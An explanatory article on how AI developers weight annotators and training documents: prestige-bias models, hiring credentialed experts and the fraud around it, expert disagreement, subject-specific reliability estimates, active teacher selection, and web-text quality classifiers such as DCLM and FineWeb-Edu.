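Suppose two surgeons, Rae and Sam, have success scores of 0.6 and 0.4, and α is one half. The first student has a 60% chance of picking Rae. If he picks Sam instead, Sam's total becomes 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 against Rae's 0.6, so the second student has a 70% chance of picking Sam. If she does, the third student has an 80% chance of picking Sam.

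Rae still gets 60% of the students on average over many repetitions, the same as if nobody looked at anyone else's choice. Egozi and Ram prove that, in general, a role model's expected following depends only on the first person's probability of choosing them. But deference makes the results vary more. In large groups, Sam ends up with more students than Rae about 38% of the time, compared with about 2% if 100 students each judged success for themselves.

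A developer will find that prestigious sources are better than average as a group, though any one of them may owe its prestige to early luck.

The damage builds up when each generation learns from the last. Egozi and Ram compare success with natural selection, which favours better variants, and prestige with genetic drift, the random change that is strongest in small populations. A population of N people behaves as if it had only αN + (1 − α) members. If α is 0.01, a population of 1,000 behaves like one of about 11.

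Suppose one of those 1,000 people has a slightly better technique, with a success score 0.5% higher than everyone else's. If people copy by success alone, the technique eventually spreads to everyone about 1% of the time. With α at 0.01, it does so about 0.11% of the time. The figure would be 0.1% for a technique with no advantage, so strong deference removes nearly all the benefit of being slightly better. When a technique does spread to everyone under strong deference, it spreads faster.

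Egozi and Ram also find a case for deference. If each person can adjust α, early choosers do best by looking at success, and late choosers do best by relying mostly on the choices already made. Late choosers then come far closer to the ideal than they could with any fixed α. But the model calculates the α that brings each person closest to the ideal, and real learners don't know the ideal. The result is best read as showing that earlier choices can contain a lot of information if the people who made them were looking at success.

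Credentials and followings also behave differently over time. *Formalising prestige bias* (Nakata, Masumi and Toya, 2024) compares prestige that comes from a person's own features, such as a title, a job or expensive clothes, with prestige that comes from being copied. It simulates 100 people who each hold one of two opinions and sometimes change their minds at random. In one version, ten people have a fixed status ten times everyone else's. In the other, a person's status is the number of people who copied them last time.

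When people rarely changed their minds at random, the two versions behaved similarly: one opinion dominated and occasionally gave way to the other. When random changes were more frequent, the version with fixed titles settled into a state with no dominant opinion. The version with followings still produced a dominant opinion, but the population could abandon it abruptly, sometimes with more than 80% switching in a single step. This happened because status had become concentrated in very few people, so when one of them switched, everyone else could follow. Nakata and colleagues think the inequality in status matters more than its movement between people.

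This simulation can't show a loss of competence because neither opinion in it is better than the other, and the team admits that the followings in it became unrealistically concentrated. But it does suggest that ten licensed doctors are a steadier source than the ten most-followed health accounts, even if both groups are equally knowledgeable, because the doctors' collective opinion is less likely to be, in effect, that of one or two people.

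### Hiring professionals

AI companies have mostly paid for annotators with credentials. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, began with large numbers of contractors doing basic labelling and gradually added better-paid people with doctorates, nursing qualifications and other advanced degrees, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal* (2025). By then, OpenAI was relying more on newer suppliers such as Mercor.

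According to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had become good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough for work. Programming was the exception, because a computer can run code to see whether it works. Financial analyses and advertisements can't be tested that way, so AI companies started paying professionals to write down in detail what makes them good.

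Mercor began in 2023 as a recruitment service and started supplying experts for AI training when developers asked for them. Gold's *This doctor is training AI to do her job* describes the work of Alice Chiao, a physician who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford. Chiao gives a model cases from her own practice, sometimes in a worried parent's words and sometimes in hospital jargon. Experts in a field agree on a rubric and mark the model's answers against it, and the model is trained to get higher marks.

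Applicants first meet an AI interviewer. Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida, said in El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* that when she described a family she had helped, the interviewer asked her to say more about the parent, much as a supervisor would. She started work within two weeks. According to 凤凰网, the interviewer, "Melvin", also asked a writer it calls Katya about particular things in her CV. Her offer required a background check and monitoring software on her computer.

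According to bianet, these systems also score how people talk, counting "ums" and words per minute and treating pace and pronunciation as signs of logical thinking. If so, they rely on the weakest part of Goldman's first kind of evidence, since a hesitant toxicologist may know far more than a fluent one.

Most figures about this market come from the companies themselves. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. That rate reflects how many people apply but is very little evidence of who gets in, since a company that chose 1,500 people out of 100,000 by lottery could report the same rate. Applicants with doctorates complain online that they can see no pattern in who succeeds. Rejected applicants are likely to complain this way, but unreliable interviews would also lead to such complaints.

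Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week, and its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that it pays out more than $1 million a day. If both claims hold for the same period and the payout is not much above $1 million, the average is around $230 per person per week. Yet recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and Katya first saw copywriting work advertised at $45 an hour and up. Most people must therefore be working very few hours or earning far less than the lawyers. Kozak is doing well, earning as much from 20 hours a week of training models as from 40 hours of social work.

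Some developers have asked for samples of work as well. To train and test models, OpenAI and another supplier, Handshake AI, asked contractors to upload real documents, spreadsheets and code from past or present jobs, together with the request that led to each, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. A spreadsheet that a demanding manager accepted is also closer to a track record than a degree is, as long as the person who uploaded it made it.

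### Whether the expert is the one answering

A credential belongs to a person, and the developer receives only text. Somebody has to check that the one produced the other.

Identity checks can fail. Forbes' *Mercor’s 23-Year-Old Billionaire Founders Grapple With Employee Fraud And North Korean Infiltration* (2026) reports that Mercor employees suspected North Korean operatives of using stolen credentials to get past the company's checks. It also reports that, according to former employees, a manager on the Anthropic project recruited his father and brother as "experts" and sent them hundreds of thousands of dollars in bonuses. Mercor said that it recovered the money and that customers lost nothing.

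In Gazetteer SF's *New troubles at Mercor*, an unnamed former employee says that the father did most of a project that called for doctoral-level computer science. This is one person's claim, and it implies that the father did know computer science. If it is true, the main loss may have been in variety, because a customer expecting the judgement of many experts would have received mostly his.

Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to supply Google with experts in various fields. According to internal documents that Inc. obtained and Futurism describes, contributors flooded the programme with gibberish, false information and text from GPT models between March 2023 and April 2024, and many of them still got paid.

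Using a chatbot is the hardest kind of substitution to catch, because the expert is still at the keyboard. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said colleagues had lost their jobs for using chatbots, and one said it happened "all the time". Mercor said its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches.

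Reviewers have little evidence for deciding whether a contractor has cheated by using AI. They are told not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable, and to judge the overall pattern instead, including repeated words, certain punctuation and suspiciously quick work. They are not allowed to tell the contractor which signs they noticed. These rules will presumably miss careful cheats and catch some honest people who write quickly and use dashes, but nobody has published error rates for either kind of mistake.

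When a doctor pastes in a chatbot's answer, the developer gives that answer the weight of a doctor's judgment. The problem is worse if several doctors use the same chatbot, because they will all repeat its mistakes and seem to confirm one another.

Another contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they either chose answers at random or picked the worst one to sabotage the training. A licence doesn't protect against that, but the methods for estimating reliability might.

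These accounts come mostly from unnamed contractors and former staff, and from the worst moments of companies that were growing very fast. They show that people can get around the checks, but not how many do.

### What a credential buys

Suppose that the checks work and the developer really does get a physicist. The gain depends on what it asks her.

Choosing people with relevant credentials can greatly improve accuracy on hard factual questions. *GPQA* (2023), a test by David Rein and colleagues, has four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, so guessing would get 25% right. People who had or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled people from outside the field got 34%, even with unrestricted web access and an average of over half an hour per question.

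If a question has four options and the wrong answers are equally tempting, a vote from someone with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 3p/(1 − p). This factor is 5.6 for an expert and 1.5 for an outsider, so it takes about four outsiders to balance one expert. The ratio overstates the experts' advantage in one respect, because *GPQA*'s question writers earned bonuses for questions that experts would get right and outsiders would get wrong. But it also assumes that outsiders' mistakes are independent, which understates the advantage, since people searching the web for the same unfamiliar term will often land on the same misleading page.

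Laypeople also have trouble noticing when an answer is bad. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), 300 people without medical training rated answers to patients' questions. Some answers came from doctors and some from a language model, and physicians had sorted the model's answers by accuracy. Participants rated even the inaccurate ones about as highly as the doctors' answers. A reward model trained on their preferences would learn to reward plausible medical errors. The developer most needs raters who notice those errors, and hiring licensed doctors provides them.

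The gain from using experts is much less certain for ordinary preference comparisons, where there may be no error to notice. MultiPref, the dataset on which two teams tested their reliability methods, has votes on each pair of answers from two ordinary crowdworkers and two people whom the project classed as experts, so the two groups can be compared directly. If the experts know something that the crowdworkers don't, they should agree with each other more than with the crowdworkers. But the difference could be small. If experts are right 80% of the time and crowdworkers 70%, the formula for pairwise agreement gives 68% agreement between two experts, 62% between an expert and a crowdworker, and 58% between two crowdworkers. A developer would need many hundreds of comparisons to detect gaps of that size reliably, and MultiPref has more than 10,000.

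Even a clear gap would not prove that the experts were right, because similar training might have taught them all to prefer long answers with technical terms.

At the extreme, some subjects, such as humour, have nothing to certify. Mercor hired comedians from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Foody told Gold that this was difficult because people disagree about what is funny, and that he needed experts who understood humour in different places. The *Lampoon* has great prestige, but that is mainly evidence that a certain audience has found its work funny.

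### When experts disagree

If credentials picked out people who know the answer, people with the same credential should give the same one. They often don't.

OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), built with 262 physicians, tests how well models answer health questions. To check its automatic grader, a version of GPT-4.1, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met specific criteria, such as sending the user to emergency care when necessary. Several physicians had already agreed that these criteria mattered. Two physicians judging the same answer agreed roughly 55% to 75% of the time, depending on the kind of case, compared with 50% by chance. The grader agreed with the physicians about as often as they agreed with one another.

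Mental-health clinicians agreed with one another somewhat more often. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers to people who showed signs of psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence on the chatbot. They agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time.

Two people who each approve 80% of answers at random will agree 68% of the time, so the clinicians' raw agreement rate of 71% could reflect a lot of shared judgement or almost none, depending on how often they approved answers.

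The agreement figures are most favorable to clinicians if approvals and disapprovals are evenly balanced. In that case, if each answer has one correct verdict and clinicians err independently, the formula for pairwise agreement implies that each clinician is right about 82% of the time at 71% agreement, and about 87% of the time at 77%. The *HealthBench* range implies an accuracy of 66% to 85%. On these assumptions, experts are good, but one expert's verdict is far from decisive. The log formula gives a clinician who is right 82% of the time a weight of 1.5, less than twice the weight of a layperson who is right 70% of the time. The developer would do better to ask more clinicians than to raise the weight of the one it has, since a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time.

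The same 71% agreement could also arise without any error. Suppose that clinicians never make mistakes but split 82 to 18 over every answer, perhaps about how soon to mention a crisis line. Two clinicians picked at random would agree 0.82² + 0.18² of the time, which is close to 71%. A developer therefore can't tell from an agreement rate alone whether clinicians are making errors or following different professional standards. Outvoting the minority corrects errors, but when standards differ, it settles an open question in the profession by headcount. Even then, a panel of three picked at random would side with the minority about 9% of the time.

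*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) examines why physicians disagree. The physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion being applied explained 15.8%. Nearly all the rest was specific to the individual case, and the physician's specialty didn't help predict it. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and to disagree about those in between. Missing information or ambiguous wording in a case more than doubled the odds of disagreement, though missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Real medical uncertainty didn't affect the odds.

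The 2.4% figure measures whether some physicians say "met" more often than others. A physician who marked at random but approved the usual share of answers would not affect it, so it doesn't show that all physicians are equally reliable or that weighting them is pointless. It does rule out the explanation that a few unusually harsh or lenient markers cause most of the trouble.

The finding about missing information is more useful in practice. If two cardiologists disagree because the case doesn't mention the patient's kidney function, one may have assumed healthy kidneys and the other may have assumed the worst. Giving one of them more weight only picks one assumption over the other. Adding the patient's kidney function to the case might settle the disagreement, and it costs less than hiring a third cardiologist.

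If a fuller description doesn't settle the disagreement, the developer can ask the cardiologists to explain their reasoning to each other. Goldman's novice learned little from the experts' arguments because she couldn't check their premises, but another cardiologist can. If one of them concedes after hearing the other's reasons, the disagreement probably came from an error that a vote might have preserved. If neither concedes, the question is open among people qualified to answer it, and a model trained on a single verdict would express more certainty than they have.

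## Expertise that holds in one subject and not in another

A medical degree is a good reason to believe a doctor about drug doses but almost no reason to believe her about tenancy law. The log formula and the reliability parameter usually give each person a single number, so her vote counts equally on both subjects.

*Context-dependent reliability* treats a source's accuracy as depending on the question. Each annotator has a separate accuracy for each kind of question, and the developer puts the one that matches the question into the log formula.

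Suppose Priya, a doctor, is right about 95% of yes-or-no questions on medicine and 55% of those on law, and the reverse is true of Owen, a lawyer. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 75%, so both get a weight of 1.10. If they make their mistakes independently, they disagree on 45.5% of medical questions, and because their weights are equal, every disagreement is a tie. A developer who settles ties by tossing a coin gets the right answer 75% of the time, the same as either of them alone.

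With a separate weight for each subject, Priya's vote on a medical question counts for 2.94 and Owen's for 0.20. When they disagree, she is right about 94% of the time, and following her raises the pair's accuracy to 95% without changing either person's votes.

Using a single number for each expert causes another problem when the developer has no answer key. Priya and Owen agree on only 54.5% of questions in each subject, slightly more than two people would by guessing. If the developer assumes that they are equally good, the formula for pairwise agreement gives each of them an accuracy of 65%, ten points below their real average.

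### How people match experts to questions

In *The Development of Selective Trust* (2018), Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy review how young children choose whom to learn from. From about age three, children ask adults about food and other children about toys. In one study, children met one person who was good at naming toys and another who was good at mending them. They asked the namer what a toy was called and took a broken toy to the mender.

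But the review also reports that children aged three to five preferred to learn new words from a strong person over a weak one, and from an attractive person over an unattractive one. Hermes and colleagues think that children start with a quick rule, "trust the better", which sorts people into good and bad regardless of what they are good at, and that children reason more carefully when this rule doesn't settle whom to trust.

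In one experiment, each child chose one of two people to lift a dumbbell and one to name unfamiliar objects. When one person was strong and the other weak, children chose the strong one for both tasks. When one was accurate and the other inaccurate, they chose the accurate one for both. But when one was strong and the other knowledgeable, they chose the strong one for lifting and the knowledgeable one for naming. Children who couldn't say afterwards which of the two was smart and which was strong had chosen at random.

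The quick rule may be more reasonable than it looks. The children had no evidence about either person's vocabulary. If abilities go together even slightly, the strong person is more likely to have the better vocabulary, and if they don't, choosing the strong person is no worse than choosing the weak one. The rule does harm only when it overrides evidence about the subject in question. A developer who ranks annotators by one overall score follows the same rule of trusting whoever is better overall, and Priya and Owen get the same score in the very situation where the children switched to more careful reasoning.

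Adults also let a person's reputation in one subject influence whether they learn from that person in another. Henrich and Broesch (2011), in *On the Nature of Cultural Transmission Networks*, studied whom Fijian villagers aged ten and over would learn from about fishing, growing yams and using medicinal plants. Villagers favoured people they thought successful or knowledgeable in the subject. But people with high standing in one subject were also more likely to be chosen as models in the others, as prestige theory predicts.

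The study measured what villagers thought of one another, so it doesn't show whether good fishers really know more about plants. They might, if the same patience and curiosity help with both. If they don't, a reputation for fishing is a misleading guide to who knows about plants. A developer faces the same uncertainty about annotators, and can reduce it by measuring how well accuracy in one subject predicts accuracy in another.

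### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne describes experts in one field who pass judgement on questions in another field where they lack expertise. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer and colds.

An expert who trespasses on another subject is harder for a developer to catch than someone with no expertise, because the expert's degree, fame and track record are all real. It can also be hard to tell who is trespassing. Suppose an unconscious man arrives at a hospital bleeding heavily, with a signed card in his wallet refusing blood transfusions. A user asks a chatbot whether the doctors may give the man blood, and Priya has to mark the answer.

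The case raises a medical question, whether he will die without blood, and a legal one, whether the card binds the doctors. On a strict reading, Priya trespasses as soon as she marks the legal part, but under Ballantyne's definition she trespasses only if she lacks competence on this point of law. She may be competent, since emergency doctors learn about consent and may have dealt with such cards, while a lawyer who has spent his career on property deeds may know less about them than she does. Her licence and her overall score on law questions don't show whether she has that competence.

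Ballantyne calls questions that draw on several fields *hybridized*. A developer can usefully split them by field. If Priya is right about consent law only 55% of the time, she gets both the medical and legal parts of a question right about 52% of the time, as would Owen on his own. Sending him the legal part and her the medical part gets both right about 90% of the time. But if her practice has made her right about consent law 85% of the time, she gets both parts right 81% of the time alone, and Owen adds only about nine points. Whether he is worth hiring therefore depends on her accuracy on consent law, rather than on law in general.

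### Learning where each annotator is skilled

*The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) builds this variation in expertise into preference learning. Its reliability parameter, β, plays the same role as *a* in the earlier formula, but depends on which two things the teacher is comparing. The *expertise problem* is to choose both teachers and questions well when the system hasn't been told any teacher's β.

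The experiments used two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four simulated teachers compared pairs of movements. Each teacher was reliable in one region of possible pairs and less reliable further from it. The learning system was PEBBLE, an existing method for training robots with a reward model. The results are averages over five runs, with standard deviations.

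| Who answered, and which pairs the system preferred | Balancing | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| Random teacher, pairs with uncertain scores | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Most expert teacher, pairs with uncertain scores | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Most expert teacher, pairs of similar movements | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Most expert teacher, a mix of both criteria | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

Asking the most expert teacher made a large difference to walking. The gain in balancing is less certain. It was 360 points, which is only about 1.7 times its standard error, because each side had just five runs and their scores varied so much. The differences among the last three rows could easily be luck.

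Daniels-Koch and Freedman also gave the system the true β for each comparison, which no developer has, so that it could pick the most expert teacher. The experiment therefore estimates how much it would help to know each teacher's specialism, but doesn't show how to identify it. Their early attempts to do so suggested that this was hard.

Preferring similar movements was meant to avoid comparisons that no teacher could judge. If one teacher understands slow walking and another understands running, neither may be able to compare a slow walk with a run. This problem mostly doesn't arise in language model training, because annotators compare two answers to the same prompt. It does arise with the transfusion question, since one draft may be better on the medicine and the other on the law.

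According to Hosseini and colleagues, the method in Czempin and others (2025) learns a neural reward model together with each annotator's expertise, which can depend on the input, from a fixed set of recorded preferences. Expertise can't fall below zero, so the method can ignore an annotator's votes but can't reverse them. It relies on a small set of trusted labels to choose which saved version of the model to keep.

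Some trusted labels are probably hard to avoid when reliability varies by subject, because the votes alone are ambiguous. If every annotator's β on medical questions doubled and every score gap between medical answers halved, all the votes would be as probable as before. Votes can therefore show that Priya is more reliable than Owen on medicine, but not whether a near-even split means that the two answers were close or that nobody on the panel knew the subject. If each person has a single β for all subjects, the annotators' records on other subjects help to settle this.

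### What an annotator is able to judge

An annotator can know a subject and still be unable to judge a particular answer, perhaps because checking its references would take an hour. According to *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, such gaps lead reward models to favour long or agreeable answers over correct ones. The paper adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how closely an annotator's vote is likely to match what that annotator really values. In a test where annotators were likely to make mistakes, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. Reliability-aware preference learning (RAPL) follows the same approach and, as Hosseini and colleagues describe it, uses estimates of each judgement's reliability to weight reward-model training.

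This kind of adjustment depends on having other comparisons that annotators could judge properly. Suppose 70% of annotators pick the longer of two answers because they can't check the facts in either. The ordinary formula scores the longer answer 0.85 higher. If the developer sets the annotators' reliability on that comparison to 0.1, each vote has about a tenth of its previous effect on the scores, and a few comparisons by people who could check the facts will outweigh those votes.

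Without those comparisons, the adjustment backfires. People with a reliability of 0.1 should split almost evenly unless one answer is far better, so the formula converts a 70% majority into a quality gap of 8.5. It assumes that unreliable annotators vote at random, but a shared preference for long answers makes them favor the same answer.

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) applies the idea that reliability depends on context to people who demonstrate a task rather than judge it. Its method, ILEED, learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from several demonstrators, along with each demonstrator's level of expertise in each situation, without anyone labeling which demonstrations are good.

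Suppose five people demonstrate driving. At roundabouts, four of them do nearly the same thing and the fifth does something different every time. A single skilled policy can explain the four well, so the system gives the fifth a low level of expertise at roundabouts and copies him less there. It can still learn from him on motorways, where he drives as steadily as the others. ILEED learned better policies than standard imitation methods, and its estimates of expertise were accurate. However, the paper leaves for later work whether the estimates match people's true skill when that skill varies by situation, which is the case that matters most here. ILEED also treats mistakes as noise, so it would presumably learn any bad habit the four steady drivers shared.

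An annotator who disagrees with the rest of a panel may be the only one who understands the example. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) describes an annotator who belongs to the community a comment affects and may know more about its context than the other annotators do. If so, the bias is in the panel's average label rather than in hers. The paper cites interviews by Kapania and others in which practitioners couldn't tell minority opinions from noise. Estimating reliability by subject helps only if the subjects are narrow enough to separate the examples she understands from the ones she doesn't, and only if her labels are checked against something other than the panel's average.

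### Choosing whom to ask

So far, the developer already has the votes and decides how much each should count. It could also choose whom to ask before paying for an answer. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that asking the most reliable person every time isn't always best.

The system assigns a probability to every possible reward function. For each teacher, it calculates how likely each answer is, how that answer would change the probabilities, and how far the updated probabilities would be from the truth on average. It asks the teacher for whom this average error is lowest.

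Suppose answer A is known to be better than answer B, but the gap in their scores is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. A perfectly reliable teacher will choose A in either case, so her choice gives no information about the gap. A less reliable teacher, with β = 1, will choose A 62% of the time if the gap is small and 95% of the time if it is large. If she chooses B, the probability of a large gap falls from 50% to 11%. Her mistakes are informative because she makes more of them when the answers are close.

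Barnett and colleagues simulated 21 teachers comparing restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they suited vegans. The teachers' reliability, β, was evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, repeated for 100 different sets of tastes, their rule for choosing which teacher to ask gave more accurate estimates of the tastes than always asking the most reliable teacher or picking one at random. The rule selected reliable teachers first, whose answers showed which restaurants were better, and then less reliable ones, whose answers showed by how much.

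This advantage depends on people's mistakes following the formula. A random click on the wrong button reveals nothing about the gap. The system also has to know the teacher's β. If she picks A 73% of the time, the gap is 1 when her β is 1, and 2 when it is 0.5. Barnett and colleagues assumed that β was known and constant, and that questions were free. They suggest letting β vary to capture specialisation, but didn't test this.

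### When asking has a cost

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds a fee for each question and lets the system decide when to stop asking. On every turn, the system either acts and earns a reward it can't see, or asks a teacher and pays that teacher's fee. It simulates many possible futures and takes the step with the highest expected total, counting later rewards a little less than earlier ones. A question is therefore worth asking only if the answer could change what the system does and raise its expected reward by enough to cover the fee.

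Their example is a program that recommends conferences to a student. Papers on applications are worth 8 points to her, papers on benchmarks 5, and theory papers 1. One conference has 80% application papers and 20% theory, for an average of 6.6. Another has 20% application papers and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If application papers were worth only 6 points, the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, and the second conference would be better even though she would still rank the three kinds of paper in the same order. The program therefore needs to learn how much more she values one kind of paper than another, as well as how she ranks them.

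The system can ask three professors, whose β values are 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 20 versions of the task, with 1,000 turns each, active selection earned more reward and learned the values of the papers more accurately than methods that asked questions for a fixed period and then stopped. When the system could decide when to ask but was assigned a professor at random, it usually failed to identify the best conference.

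These comparisons favour active selection more than they might appear to. The fixed-period methods always asked the professor with a β of 0.01, who would prefer an 8-point paper to a 1-point paper only about 52% of the time. The random version asked the one good professor a third of its questions. The results are good evidence for finding the expert and asking her, but they are little evidence about the value of less reliable teachers. The choices of the professor with a β of 0.01 would differ so little between a 6-point and an 8-point application paper that it would take tens of thousands of questions to tell the two apart.

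Freedman and colleagues then treated three kinds of Covid test as teachers in a simulated vaccine trial. They priced a symptom survey at $1.20, an antigen test at $42 and a PCR test at $62, and the more expensive tests were more reliable. Active selection identified the better of two vaccines with few tests, while the fixed-period methods needed far more to identify it. A strategy that tested nobody and chose at random among the two vaccines and no vaccine earned slightly more reward than active selection, but never learned which vaccine worked.

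That last result is awkward because the system was trying to maximise reward. The lost turns probably explain more of it than the fees do. The paper lists the PCR fee as 0.31 points, while even a turn without a vaccine earns 5 points on average and a turn with the best vaccine earns 7.5. (The text's scaling factor implies fees ten times as high, but even those would be smaller than the value of a turn.) In annotation, by contrast, a developer can usually keep training while waiting for a doctor's answer, so the doctor's fee matters much more than the delay, and the best balance between cheap and expensive teachers could be different.

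The planner is also far from ready for a large language model. It tracks probabilities over a small table of possible rewards, and Freedman and colleagues say that a neural reward model would need approximations. They warn that if the reliability estimates are biased against some groups, the system will ask those groups less often. The bias could then persist, because those groups would have few chances to show that the estimates are wrong.

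Simpler rules may provide much of the benefit. *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts* (2025) describes one by Welinder and others. It collects labels for each image until the answer is certain enough or a spending limit is reached, then approves new annotators whose labels seem good. A developer could run the same procedure separately for medicine and law, and Priya would be approved for one and still on trial for the other.

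### Fewer labels for each weight

Rating annotators separately in each subject leaves less evidence for each rating. Suppose a developer has 100 known-answer questions for each annotator. An annotator who is right 75% of the time in every subject will score between 67 and 83 on about 95% of such tests. If the questions are spread over 20 subjects, the same annotator answers only five in each, and will get all five right in about five subjects and two or fewer right in about two. If the developer adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each score, two out of five becomes three out of seven. This is still below half, so the annotator gets a negative weight in that subject, and the developer treats a good annotator's votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

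One remedy is to start from his overall accuracy and let the evidence from each subject move it:

estimate = (right answers in the subject + k × overall accuracy) ÷ (answers in the subject + k)

The number k is how many answers the overall record counts for. It should be large when people are about equally good at everything and small when they specialise. Villagers who ask a good fisher about yams are in effect using a large k. If accuracy typically varies by 5 points from subject to subject around an average of 75%, a standard calculation gives k = 74. If it varies by 20 points, as Priya's and Owen's does, k is about 4. Five right answers out of five in medicine would then raise Priya's estimated accuracy in medicine from 75% to 89%, compared with 77% if k were 74.

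A developer can also use fewer subjects. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (2021) describes models by Fang and others that estimate one level of expertise for each pair of annotator and topic. With 200 annotators and 20 topics, that still means 4,000 estimates, and some will go out of date as annotators learn. One model in the survey accounts for this by letting the worst annotator learn from the best. Very fine divisions may not be worth the trouble. In the analysis of HealthBench, a physician's specialty didn't help to predict disagreement, though a comparison of specialists' accuracy would be stronger evidence.

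Two-option questions make the shortage worse, since REALM did poorly on them even when it had only one number per person to estimate. Ranking annotators is easier. When Ghiasvand and colleagues simulated groups of five or ten annotators with graded levels of skill, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was between 0.82 and 1. A developer can decide to send a medical question to Priya rather than Owen knowing only that she is better at medicine, whereas weighting their votes requires an estimate of how much better she is. With few labels per subject, it is therefore safer to use the skill estimates to choose whom to ask than to weight votes.

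## How documents are weighted

A developer can test a few hundred annotators subject by subject, but not everyone who has written a web page. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project that compares ways of choosing training text, started from 200 billion documents. At that scale, developers rely on signals that a computer can calculate for every page. Early signals measured popularity, while most current ones measure how closely a page resembles examples that somebody chose as good.

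### Votes and links

For GPT-2, OpenAI collected web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three upvotes. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) examined OpenWebText, an open copy of that collection. Just 1% of its 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most, at 1.5% each. Reddit's users, whose votes selected the pages, weren't typical of the public. In 2016, 71% were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29.

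As with prestige among people, a vote is useful if the voter could see the quality of the page, and many Reddit users presumably vote on the headline. Links have the same weakness, because people link to shops and login pages for reasons unrelated to how much a reader would learn there. *DataComp-LM* tested keeping only the top 20% of pages by PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it and was the method behind Google's early search engine. A model trained on those pages scored 26.1 on a set of 22 tests, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, compared with 27.5 without the filter. The researchers couldn't measure much of the variation between runs, so the gap may be luck, but they found no sign that PageRank helped.

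### Building a quality classifier

Most developers now use a quality classifier instead. The *DataComp-LM* team built the one for its own dataset, DCLM, in four steps:

1. It collected about 200,000 documents that it considered good.
2. It drew about 200,000 more at random from web pages that had already passed filters for spam and other obvious junk.
3. It trained fastText, a small and very fast model, to tell the two groups apart by their wording.
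4. It scored every page with that model and kept the top 10%.

Nobody labels any page as bad. The comparison group is simply the ordinary web, good pages included, and this affects what the score means. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, set out the formula for a perfectly trained classifier:

score = g / (g + w)

Here g is how common a kind of page is among the good examples, and w is how common it is on the ordinary web. Suppose recipes make up 2% of the good examples and 4% of ordinary pages, while explanations of the tides make up 0.1% and 0.01%. Recipes score 0.33 and explanations of the tides score 0.91, even though recipes are 20 times as common among the good examples. A high score therefore means that a page resembles the good examples more than ordinary pages, which isn't the same as being typical of the good examples.

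Strict cut-offs have worked well. In *DataComp-LM*, a model trained on the top 10% of documents scored 41.0, compared with 39.8 for the top 15% and 38.7 for the top 20%. But a strict filter can leave too little text, especially in languages other than English, and the developer then has to train on the same text repeatedly.

In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) tested repeated training on selected German web pages. They kept 5% of 496 million pages, or 28 billion tokens, and trained a small model on them for 3.6 passes. It averaged 39.2% on six tests, while a model trained for one pass on 100 billion tokens of random German web text averaged 34.4%. But repetition doesn't make up for a poor selection. A model trained for 4.8 passes on a German collection filtered by another team averaged 33.1%, lower than the model trained on random text.

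### What DCLM and FineWeb-Edu treated as good

The classifier's makers must define "good" before it can score anything. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes FineWeb-Edu, another widely used collection, whose makers chose a quite different definition from the DCLM team's.

| | DCLM | FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| What counted as good | Instructions with answers, and popular explanations from Reddit | Pages useful for teaching at school level |
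| Who or what chose | Researchers picked the collections by trial, and Reddit users voted for the explanations | Llama 3 70B scored pages from 0 to 5, following the researchers' prompt |
| Examples for the classifier | About 400,000, half of them good | 410,000 pages with scores |
| What stayed | Top 10% of documents | Pages scoring 3 or more, about 9% of the tokens |

DCLM's instructions came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of mostly AI-generated text for training chatbots. The explanations came from high-scoring posts on "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, so popularity still influenced what counted as good.

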